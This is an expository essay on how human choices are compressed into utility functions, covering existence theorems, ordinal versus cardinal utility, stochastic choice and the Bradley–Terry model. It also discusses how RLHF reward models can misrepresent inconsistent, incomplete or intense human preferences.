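# How much is lost when human behavior is compressed into a single utility function

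## What does it mean to describe behavior with a utility function?

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, philosophers use them to work out what a rational person would do, and AI developers fit very similar functions to human judgments when they train chatbots. In each case, the function compresses a person's many separate choices into a short list of numbers, from which anyone should be able to recover the choices.

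According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure it and that social scientists should make do with comparisons. After that, economists treated the comparisons as basic and used utility numbers as a convenient way to write them down.

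Suppose Marta's canteen serves two dishes a day from a list of four, and she has now faced every possible pair once.

| On the menu | Marta takes |
|---|---|
| curry or soup | curry |
| curry or sandwich | curry |
| curry or salad | curry |
| soup or sandwich | soup |
| soup or salad | soup |
| sandwich or salad | sandwich |

We can assign curry 4, soup 3, the sandwich 2 and salad 1. In every row Marta took the dish with the higher number, so these four numbers reproduce all six choices. The numbers 90, 12, 11 and −5 would work just as well, because only their order matters here.

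The dishes are the options, and they exclude one another because Marta eats only one lunch. A choice is what she does, and an observer can write it down. A preference is the comparison in her mind that usually lies behind the choice, such as liking curry better than soup. If she likes two dishes equally, she is indifferent between them, and they get the same number. Her choice can differ from her preference, for instance when she takes the soup because the line for curry is too long. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without the mental part, but economists have largely not followed him.

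If one row changes, so that Marta takes the salad when offered curry or salad, and the other rows stay the same, then salad needs a higher number than curry, curry a higher number than soup, soup a higher number than the sandwich, and the sandwich a higher number than salad. No four numbers can do this, because salad's number would have to be larger than itself. The best set is still the original 4, 3, 2, 1, which matches five of the six rows.

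Some changes would still leave a ranking. If Marta had taken the sandwich over the soup, those two dishes would have swapped numbers. Three of the six rows can each be flipped alone and still leave a ranking, while flipping any one of the other three produces a circle. Careful choices can also produce a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a shopper whose reasonable preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments form one. Each box has a red, a green and a blue ball. The shopper prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is prettier, the second to the third because of the green ball, and the third to the first because of the blue.

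A utility function can describe only some of the possible patterns of choice. With four dishes and no ties, there are 64 ways to fill in the right-hand column, and only 24 of them correspond to a ranking. With ten dishes, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to fill in the column, of which roughly one in ten million corresponds to a ranking. These counts don't measure how often real people's choices fail to fit a ranking. For a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences are complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

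An option can also be a lottery, which leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, a voucher might get Marta curry nine times in ten and salad otherwise. Suppose she finds this voucher exactly as good as a guaranteed bowl of soup. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so soup's utility is nine-tenths of the way from salad's to curry's. The distances between utilities are now meaningful as well as their order, though what those distances represent remains in dispute.

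### When the same question gets two answers

Marta's table has one answer per pair, but real people sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents answered differently the second time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

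People give inconsistent answers even when money depends on them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, paid people according to their choices between lotteries and asked each question three times. When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the subjects changed their answer on at least one question, and 71% did so even when the repeats came in a row and they knew it. Nearly all of the changes were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and most of those who varied their answers in a row said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median rater gave clearly conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

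The data are usually choice probabilities, or how often people pick A when they can have A or B. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes two sources of randomness in these choices: people differ from one another, and the same person chooses differently from one occasion to the next. If a canteen's customers choose curry over soup 70% of the time, it may have ten regulars who each choose curry seven days in ten, or seven who always choose it and three who never do.

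Getting from probabilities to scores takes one more step. The odds of A over B are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. If Marta takes curry over soup 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about 1.10. An even split has log-odds of 0, and a 25% share has log-odds of −1.10. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every pair obeys one equation:

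log [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = score of A − score of B

Solved for the probability, this becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The Elo system used to rate chess players today is closely related.

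The equation depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. When two scores are close, it predicts something close to a coin flip. This fits a common finding that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reviews the evidence for this. But in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the gap in expected utility between two lotteries did little to predict who would switch.

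Log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so odds multiply. Suppose Marta takes curry over soup 75% of the time (odds of 3) and soup over the sandwich two times in three (odds of 2). Under the model, her odds of taking curry over the sandwich must then be 3 × 2 = 6, so she takes curry about 86% of the time. Scores of 0 for the sandwich, 0.69 for soup and 1.79 for curry reproduce all three rates.

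But suppose she takes curry over the sandwich only 60% of the time. Ranking curry first, soup second and the sandwich third still predicts her majority choice in every pair, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit the rates. The gap between curry and the sandwich must be the largest because it is the sum of the other two, yet her choices between them are the least decided. Replacing the logarithm with another curve would not help, as long as larger gaps go with more lopsided choices. Choice rates must therefore meet much stricter conditions to fit Bradley–Terry scores than to fit a ranking.

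### From comparisons to a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses this model to train AI systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) credits Christiano and colleagues with showing in 2017 that human comparisons could train an agent without an explicit reward function, and Ouyang and colleagues with setting out the standard three stages for language models in 2022. Developers first train a language model on a small set of good example answers. They then show people a prompt with two answers, record which one each person prefers, and use the Bradley–Terry equation to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, so that differences in score match the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, they train the language model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible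 response to a prompt, to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. The optimization strength, β, sets the balance between score and penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a large β, even a small gap in score between two answers can shift a great deal of probability from one to the other. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups these methods with RLHF as preference fine-tuning.

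### Three losses and two kinds of error

The single score can fall short of the choices in three ways, and it can do badly on one while doing well on another.

A utility function can fail to predict choices accurately. Marta chooses curry over soup 75% of the time, soup over the sandwich 67% of the time, and curry over the sandwich 60% of the time. With equally many questions about each pair, the scores that make her recorded choices most probable give rates of about 65%, 56% and 70%. These scores rank the dishes correctly, but each rate is off by roughly ten percentage points. Some wrong predictions are unavoidable, however. If Marta really does choose curry over soup 75% of the time, anyone who always bets on curry will lose a quarter of the bets, however good the scores. The loss from using a utility function is therefore how much worse it predicts than the best prediction anyone could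 make.

A score can also rank options wrongly, which is worse if someone is going to act on the ranking. Suppose Marta chooses curry over soup 55% of the time, curry over salad 60% of the time, and soup over salad 95% of the time. She favors curry in both of its pairings, but the best-fitting scores put soup first because its strong record against salad raises its score. Under those scores, she would choose curry over soup only about 41% of the time. A reward model with this fault would steer a policy toward soup, even though she prefers curry.

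The remaining loss is intensity, or how much a person cares. Imagine two colleagues who always choose soup over the sandwich, one because she slightly prefers it and the other because bread makes him ill. Their choices are identical, so any function fitted to them will treat the two colleagues alike. It can predict both people's choices perfectly and rank the dishes correctly, yet omit that bread makes one of them ill. Choice rates do not obviously recover the difference in intensity, because when each colleague chooses the same dish every time, the Bradley–Terry fit pushes the difference in scores toward infinity for both.

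Whether more data would help depends on why the utility function falls short. Suppose a researcher asks Marta to choose between curry and soup only 20 times. At a true rate of 75%, she would take curry 15 times on average, but she could easily take it 13 or 17 times, and that random variation would carry over into the fitted scores. This is estimation error, which comes from too little data or imperfect training. With 2,000 questions, the observed rate would typically be within about one percentage point of the true rate. More data would not shrink the ten-point errors in the fitted rates above, because that calculation already used Marta's exact probabilities. Those errors are representation error, which remains even with unlimited data when no single utility function fits the choices.

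Halpern and colleagues ask what reward model fitting would produce if a developer knew the population's true choice probability for every pair of answers and could give each answer any score. This separates the error caused by using a single set of scores from the error caused by limited data or training. Actual developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons, and their reward models must also score answers nobody has compared. When such a model mispredicts a new comparison, the cause could be the sample, the training, the rater's inconsistency, or the fact that no single set of scores fits the choices. The error alone is not enough to identify which.

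## What must be true of choices for a utility function to exist?

If there are finitely many options and preferences are complete and transitive, you can build a utility function by giving each option one point for every option it beats. In Marta's original table, curry beats three dishes, soup beats two, the sandwich beats one and salad beats none, so the utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If Marta prefers curry to soup, then by transitivity curry beats everything that soup beats. It also beats soup, so its count is at least one higher. If she is indifferent between two dishes, they beat the same dishes and get the same count.

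Counting how many dishes each dish is chosen over fails if Marta chooses salad over curry, because her choices then form a cycle. Curry and soup are each chosen over two dishes, so their counts tie even though she chooses curry over soup.

A small change extends the method to an endless list. Number the options, and make beating the nth one worth 1/2ⁿ points. An option's total can't exceed 1, and the rest of the argument stays the same. This covers chatbot answers, since every answer is a finite string of characters and all such strings fit in one list, ordered by length. Complete and transitive preferences over answers therefore always have a utility function. (For shoppers whose purchases economists observe at changing prices, Afriat's theorem gives a related test.)

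### Options that vary continuously

Complete and transitive preferences may not have a utility function when there are too many options to list, such as all the possible amounts of a medicine. Suppose a patient compares treatments by the chance of survival and considers comfort only when the chances are exactly equal. Economists call this ranking lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The ranking is complete and transitive, but the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents it.

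Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, give a short proof that no such function exists. Suppose one did. At each survival chance, the most comfortable treatment would have a higher utility than the least comfortable one, leaving a gap between the two utilities. Gaps for different survival chances can't overlap, because the patient prefers even the least comfortable treatment with better survival to the most comfortable one with worse survival. Every gap contains a fraction, so each survival chance would have a fraction of its own. But there are too few fractions for this, because mathematicians can put all the fractions in a list but can't do the same for all the numbers between 0 and 1.

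Debreu's theorem excludes such cases by adding continuity, which means roughly that a small enough change to the options never reverses a strict preference. The patient violates this because they prefer full comfort to no comfort when both treatments offer 80% survival, but any increase in the uncomfortable treatment's survival chance, however small, reverses that preference. For options made up of amounts of several goods, Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences have a continuous utility function. Similar options then have similar utilities, and a shopper with a fixed budget always has a best affordable option.

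A utility function can exist under a weaker condition than continuity. As Gorno and Monteiro describe Debreu's condition, there must be a list of reference options that includes, for any two options where someone strictly prefers one to the other, an option that lies between them or ties with either. For someone who prefers more money to less, the fractional amounts can make up this list. The patient would need a separate reference treatment for every survival chance, which is more than even an infinite list can hold.

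In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticized Fama and Miller's finance textbook for missing this condition and claiming that completeness and transitivity are enough when the options are infinitely many bundles of goods. He added that a utility function can fail to exist even with a single good, and that replacing the one number with an infinite sequence of numbers, compared lexicographically, doesn't always solve the problem.

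The gap matters little in practice for data. If a hospital records survival and comfort in whole percentage points, then 101 × survival + comfort represents the patient's ranking perfectly, because one point of survival outweighs the whole comfort scale. Any finite set of complete and transitive choices has a utility function, so no experiment could show that continuity had failed.

### Gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that preferences over lotteries have an expected utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two are:

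- Continuity: if Marta prefers curry to soup and soup to salad, then some lottery between curry and salad is exactly as good as soup.
- Independence: she likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when she likes αp + (1 − α)r at least as much as αq + (1 − α)r, for any third lottery r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1.

Their proof shows how to find the utilities. Marta's best dish, curry, gets 1 and her worst, salad, gets 0. The utility of any other dish is the chance of curry in the curry-or-salad voucher that she finds exactly as good. She was indifferent between soup and a voucher with a 90% chance of curry, so soup gets 0.9. Suppose the matching chance for the sandwich is 40%, so it gets 0.4.

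Suppose she can choose between the sandwich and a coin flip that gives soup on heads and salad on tails. She finds soup exactly as good as the 90% voucher, so by independence, replacing soup with the voucher leaves the coin flip exactly as good. The coin flip then gives a 45% chance of curry (half of 90%) and salad otherwise. The sandwich is only as good as a 40% chance of curry, so she should take the coin flip. The coin flip's average utility is also 0.45, which is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.

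The claim that a 45% chance of curry is better than a 40% chance also depends on independence. The two vouchers give the same meal 95% of the time (curry 40%, salad 55%). In the remaining 5%, one gives curry and the other gives salad. Marta prefers curry to salad, and by independence the shared 95% doesn't affect that preference, so she prefers the voucher with the 45% chance.

If Marta's choices satisfy the axioms, the two numbers 0.9 and 0.4 determine how she ranks all of the infinitely many lotteries over the four dishes. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but her preferences determine that soup lies nine-tenths of the way from salad to curry.

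Independence is plausible for lotteries because only one of the outcomes happens, so the outcomes can't interact. It is much less plausible for things that a person consumes together. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it. For example, someone may prefer plain milk to black coffee but prefer coffee with sugar to milk with sugar. Whether people's choices between lotteries satisfy independence is an empirical question, and philosophers also dispute whether they should, partly through "money pump" arguments about people who can be led to trade their money away.

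Continuity can also fail. Suppose the worst outcome is a fatal allergic reaction instead of salad, and Marta would not accept any chance of it, however small, to get curry in place of soup. Then no voucher is exactly as good as soup, so the recipe gives soup no number. For such cases, *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a replacement that gives each lottery a series of expected utilities. A person compares the first entries and moves to the next only if those are equal. Here the first entry would be the chance of avoiding the fatal reaction.

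### Choice rates

When answers vary between occasions, the conditions must apply to choice rates. The mildest condition is weak stochastic transitivity: if people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that the majority choices form a ranking exactly when this holds. The counting method then works on the majority choices, but the counts don't measure the size of the majorities.

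A stronger condition is that the probability of choosing the higher-scored option rises with the gap in scores, following the same curve for every pair. The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition, as does psychologist L. L. Thurstone's older model, which uses the bell curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits. Bradley–Terry is stricter than the condition requires because it specifies the curve in advance.

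The table shows how the conditions differ. In every row, people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Only the rate for A over C changes.

| A over C | Majority choices form a ranking | Some curve fits | Bradley–Terry fits | Log-odds around the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | no | no | no | 2.10 |
| 60% | yes | no | no | 1.29 |
| 75% | yes | yes | no | 0.60 |
| 84.5% | yes | yes | yes | 0.00 |

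The 75% row is transitive by any ordinary standard. People prefer A to B, B to C and, most strongly, A to C. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would fit if a gap of 1 meant 70% and a gap of 2 meant 75%. But on the Bradley–Terry curve, doubling a gap that gives 70% must give 84.5%.

For an exact test, the last column adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under Bradley–Terry this sum must be zero, because each log-odds is a difference of scores and (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. In the 75% row the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.10 = 0.60, so that row fails the test.

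Conversely, *The Bradley-Terry condition is L₁-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) proves that if every triple sums to zero, Bradley–Terry scores exist. The proof constructs them by giving one dish, say salad, a score of 0 and every other dish its log-odds against salad. Any two other dishes form a triple with salad, and because that triple sums to zero, their log-odds against each other must equal the difference between their scores. So only the triples that contain salad need to be checked. With ten dishes, that means 36 triples instead of 120.

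Those 36 checks also measure how much the model assumes. Ten dishes form 45 pairs, and the choice rates for those pairs could in principle all vary independently. Bradley–Terry has nine free numbers, one for each dish except the one fixed at zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that, for n options, the model reduces n(n − 1)/2 free rates to n − 1 free numbers. For 100 options, 4,950 become 99.

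The test is easier to interpret in a second form, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to Luce and Suppes, who called it the product rule. It requires circular answers to a triple to be equally likely in both directions. In the 84.5% row, if the answers to the three questions are independent, people choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 7.6% of the time, and they produce the opposite circle equally often. Someone who fits Bradley–Terry perfectly therefore still answers this triple in a circle about 15% of the time, so a few circles in a dataset are not evidence against the model. In the 75% row, the two circles occur about 12% and 7% of the time, and that imbalance is the evidence against the model.

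Detecting it takes a lot of data because the choice rates must be estimated precisely. With 100 independent choices per pair, random variation would typically move the sum in the 75% row by about 0.39, so an observed 0.60 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 choices per pair, the typical variation falls to about 0.12. Georgakopoulos and Tyros show that a test needs very few triples if the rates are known exactly. If fitting any Bradley–Terry model would require changing the rates by at least five percentage points on average, then 22 randomly chosen triples have at least a two-thirds chance of including one that fails, no matter how many options there are.

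A dataset can also pass the test because of how it was built. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry fits automatically if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. Suppose a "good" source produces answer A 40% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while a "bad" source produces A 10% of the time and B 20%. A record will then show A beating B with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and B beating A with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Scores of log 4 for A and 0 for B reproduce these 4-to-1 odds, even if nobody ever compared the two answers. A good fit to such data is evidence about the sources and has little bearing on whether human preferences have this form.

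### From pairs to larger menus

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition that covers menus of any size. His choice axiom states that the probability of choosing curry from the full menu equals the probability of choosing any dish from a smaller group that includes curry, multiplied by the probability of choosing curry when only that group is offered. Suppose the canteen offers all four dishes and customers choose curry 50% of the time, soup 25%, the sandwich 15% and salad 10%. They choose either curry or soup 75% of the time, so the axiom implies that if the canteen offers only those two, 50/75, or two-thirds, will choose curry.

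The odds of curry over soup are 2 to 1 on both menus. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) notes that the axiom is equivalent to this constancy of the odds, which economists know as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When every option has some chance of being chosen, Luce's theorem gives each one a score such that

P(A from a menu) = e^(score of A) / sum of e^(score) over the menu

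Luce's axiom implies the Bradley–Terry equation for choices between two options. But choices from pairs can fit the equation exactly even when choices from larger menus violate the axiom, so an experiment that offers only pairs would miss the violation.

### Incomplete preferences

Theorists who use the completeness axiom have doubted it more than any other. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called it "very dubious" as an idealization, and Robert Aumann, who found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint," meaning even as a standard for rational people. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a version of expected utility theory that doesn't require it.

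Having no preference between two options because they are hard to compare is different from being indifferent between them. If Marta were indifferent between becoming a chef and becoming a teacher, an extra $100 a year for the chef's job would make her prefer it. If she can't compare the two careers, the extra $100 probably won't give her a preference.

Aumann looked for a single function that gives A a higher number than B whenever a person prefers A to B. Such functions exist under very mild conditions. Gorno and Monteiro prove that for any countable set of options, it is enough that no cycle of comparisons contains a strict preference. The recorded preferences need not be complete or even transitive, so the result covers an observer who has seen only some of a person's comparisons. The person also never strictly prefers another available option to the one with the highest number. But nobody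 can recover the preferences from the numbers, because equal numbers may mean indifference or a failure to compare, and one option may have a higher number than another even though the person doesn't prefer it.

A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked, which a single function cannot. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists if preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than completeness, with a suitable form of continuity. A person then likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes the result as a refinement of Aumann's. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that if the set contains only one function,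 the preferences are complete and ordinary expected utility applies.

Suppose Marta cares about taste and health and has no settled rate of exchange between them:

| | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 0 |
| Soup | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sandwich | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Salad | 0 | 1 |

She can't rank curry against salad, because each is higher than the other in one column. She prefers soup to the sandwich, since soup is higher in both. She can also rank some gambles on dishes she can't compare. A coin flip between curry and salad is worth 0.5 in each column, so it's worse than soup and better than the sandwich.

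A single utility function would have to set how much taste counts relative to health. Averaging the columns equally gives curry and salad 0.5 each, which implies indifference. Putting 60% of the weight on taste makes curry better, and putting 60% on health makes salad better, but neither ranking comes from the original preferences. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) argues that compressing such preferences into one function either discards information or forces an arbitrary aggregation. Interfaces that force a choice can hide this problem, because a rater who must click on one of two chatbot answers leaves the same kind of record whether or not she could compare them.

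The set of functions is not quite unique, since adding a weighted average of taste and health as a third column would change none of Marta's preferences. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, shows that the preferences determine the set apart from changes of this kind and changes of scale. He extends the theorem to endless lists of outcomes and shows that, for lotteries with finitely many prizes, it can fail when the possible outcomes are too numerous for even an endless list. He also studies preferences that need not satisfy transitivity or continuity either, only independence and the trivial requirement that every lottery be at least as good as itself. Such preferences correspond to a collection of groups of utility functions, and a person likes p at least as much as q when every group contains at least one function that gives p at least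 as high an expected utility as q.

### Differences too small to notice

Transitivity can also fail for indifference alone. Imagine 301 bowls of soup, each with a hundredth of a gram more salt than the one before. Marta can't taste the difference between neighboring bowls, so she is indifferent between them. But the last bowl has three grams more salt than the first, and she finds it inedible. An ordinary utility function would have to give each bowl the same number as its neighbor, so all 301 would have the same number. Gorno and Monteiro point out that even their one-way functions can't handle this case, because those functions also give equal numbers to options a person is indifferent between.

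Luce's solution, in 1956, was the semiorder, in which a person prefers A to B only if A's utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1 and three bowls have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, Marta is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but she prefers the third to the first. Strict preferences are still transitive. For finitely many options, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that such utilities exist exactly when strict preferences meet three conditions. First, no option beats itself. Second, if A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B. Third, if A beats B and B beats C, then any fourth option either loses to A or beats C. This third condition is needed because A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so no option can be within one threshold of both.

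Semiorders and Bradley–Terry differ on whether repeated choices can reveal a small difference. Under Bradley–Terry, a tiny gap in score might move Marta's choice rate from 50% to 50.2%, so an observer could rank two neighboring bowls by offering them enough times. In a semiorder, repeating the question would never help. The observer would have to find a third bowl that Marta can tell apart from one of the two but not from the other.

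## What do the numbers in a utility function mean?

Suppose one function gives options A, B and C the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 10, 2 and 1. Both rank A first, B second and C third, so they predict the same choice from every pair. But they rank a coin flip that yields A on heads and C on tails differently. The flip averages 2 under the first function, which makes it as good as B, and 5.5 under the second, which makes it much better than B.

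Anyone who averages utilities therefore needs to know whether the size of the difference between A's utility and B's is meaningful. RLHF also depends on the size of these differences, because it trains a policy to get a high average score.

### The case for using only the order

Nineteenth-century economists thought the sizes of the numbers meant something. They explained demand by diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra cup of tea adds less utility than the one before. Pareto showed that a theory of demand needed only each consumer's ranking of the available baskets of goods. John Hicks and Roy Allen completed this work in the 1930s.

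On an ordinal scale, only the ranking matters, so any change to the numbers that keeps their order is allowed. For example, if zero, one, two and three cups of tea have utilities of 0, 10, 16 and 18, each cup adds less than the last. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 9 give the same ranking, but with them each cup adds more than the last. So the claim that marginal utility diminishes is neither true nor false on an ordinal scale.

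In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out that this position, ordinalism, combines several claims that people can accept separately. Ordinalists hold that utility only represents preferences, that preferences only rank options, and that choices reveal nothing beyond the ranking. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that preferences are more than a ranking because they also vary in strength. A person might prefer hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than she prefers tea to herbal tea.

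Ordinalism was attractive because it rested on choices, which an observer can record. But *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that Samuelson's strict standard for what counts as a meaningful concept left economists without an accepted language for describing any richer information about utility.

### Numbers from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced cardinal utility by looking at choices between lotteries. Marta's choices between vouchers gave utilities of 1 for curry, 0.9 for soup, 0.4 for the sandwich and 0 for salad. Multiplying these by 20 and adding 50 gives 70, 68, 58 and 50, which doesn't change her ranking of lotteries.

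Squaring the numbers is not allowed, although it keeps the dishes in the same order. Soup would fall to 0.81, and a voucher with an 85% chance of curry (and salad otherwise) would average 0.85. The voucher would rank above soup, but Marta prefers soup to any voucher with less than a 90% chance of curry.

But if someone averages first and squares afterwards, the voucher gets about 0.72 and soup gets 0.81, which is the right order again. So Marta's preferences fix the gaps between utilities only once we have decided to value a lottery at its average utility. Baccelli and Mongin call such utilities "relatively cardinal." This dependence on averaging caused a good deal of confusion in the 1950s. The economist William Baumol argued in 1958, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index was "just an ordinal measure" in the sense earlier economists had in mind. Baccelli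 and Mongin reply that people who called it ordinal overlooked how much more tightly the averaging rule restricts the numbers.

The permitted changes differ between the kinds of scale:

| Scale | Changes that leave it valid | What the numbers establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility | any that keep the order | which option ranks higher |
| Utility from gambles | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number | how large one gap is relative to another |
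| Bradley–Terry score | adding a constant | the log-odds of each choice |

Bradley–Terry scores allow the fewest transformations, because even doubling them changes the predicted choice rates. A rate of 75%, for example, would become 90%.

### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

Suppose Marta prefers a coin flip between w and z to a coin flip between y and x. Expected utility theory then implies

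½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x)

which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

The utility gaps in the second line reflect her choices between gambles, and don't necessarily show that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. For example, she would rather have soup for certain than a coin flip between curry and salad, so the gap between soup and salad is larger than the gap between curry and soup.

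But Marta might demand a 90% chance of curry before giving up the soup because she likes soup almost as much as curry, or because she likes it about halfway between the other two dishes and hates leaving her lunch to chance. In the second case, her colleague Ben might like all three dishes exactly as much as she does, not mind gambling, and accept a 50% chance. Soup would then get a utility of 0.9 for her and 0.5 for him only because they feel differently about gambling.

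The argument that the numbers measure strength of preference goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Most people would take a billion dollars for certain over a coin flip for two billion, and the obvious reason is that the second billion would improve their lives much less than the first. On this view, people's caution about gambles is evidence of how much they value the outcomes.

Many of the theorists who built expected utility theory rejected this reading. In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the utility that William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall used to explain riskless choices from the index that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from risky ones. Leonard Savage warned the same year against confusing the new index with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations," as Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002).

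Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave what seems to me the decisive argument in 1957.

They pointed out that the axioms are only about which lottery a person prefers. None concerns how strongly she prefers one dish to another, so that strength can't be derived from them. The algebra above is correct, but it only restates her choices between coin flips. Baccelli and Mongin add that extra axioms could connect the two quantities, and that anyone who used them would have to defend them as claims about people.

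The dispute matters most when someone adds up utilities across people. John Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem of 1955 concerns a moral observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. As *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) summarizes it, if the observer and the individuals all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the observer respects the individuals' unanimous preferences, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Harsanyi took this to justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

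Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about sums of utilities derived from choices between gambles, which may not measure well-being. If Marta's 0.9 for soup comes from her dislike of gambling, a planner who adds up utilities will treat giving her soup instead of salad as nine-tenths as valuable as giving her curry instead of salad, even when no gamble is involved.

Later replies disagree about what Harsanyi needed to show. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds their defense of Harsanyi inadequate. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions whether "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own. If the word doesn't pick out one quantity,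 Sen can't fault Harsanyi for measuring the wrong one. *Welfare vs. Utility* is closer to the critics' view. It argues that Harsanyi implicitly makes society neutral toward risk itself, overriding its members' attitudes, and proposes using their average attitude instead.

Greaves's reply weakens the objection to Harsanyi, but it doesn't make the two quantities equal. Marta and Ben could still differ about every gamble even if they agreed about every dish.

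Measuring utility from gambles is also difficult. When Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried it in 1957, they first needed an event that their subjects treated as having an even chance. Baccelli and Mongin recount that this was harder than expected, because people seemed to prefer betting on heads over tails, or on odd numbers over even ones. The researchers eventually used a die marked with two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, and offered bets of a few cents. The results did not settle whether expected utility theory was correct. Moscati's *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (2017) describes how early confidence in such measurements gave way to skepticism from the mid-1970s. If a person's choices violate the independence axiom, measurements from different gambles can give the same dish different utilities.

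### Asking about differences directly

Instead of using gambles, a researcher could ask Marta whether moving from soup to curry would be a bigger improvement than moving from salad to the sandwich. Pareto dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took them up in 1934, and in 1936 Franz Alt proved that, under suitable axioms, they yield a utility function whose differences match the person's judgments. Allen objected that no act of choice could express these judgments, so economists would have to rely on introspection or asking people.

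In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed, but did not run, an experiment that would use choices to compare differences in utility. A person who has a toaster and a floor waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement she prefers. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most promising approach because it uses choices and its axioms concern differences from the start.

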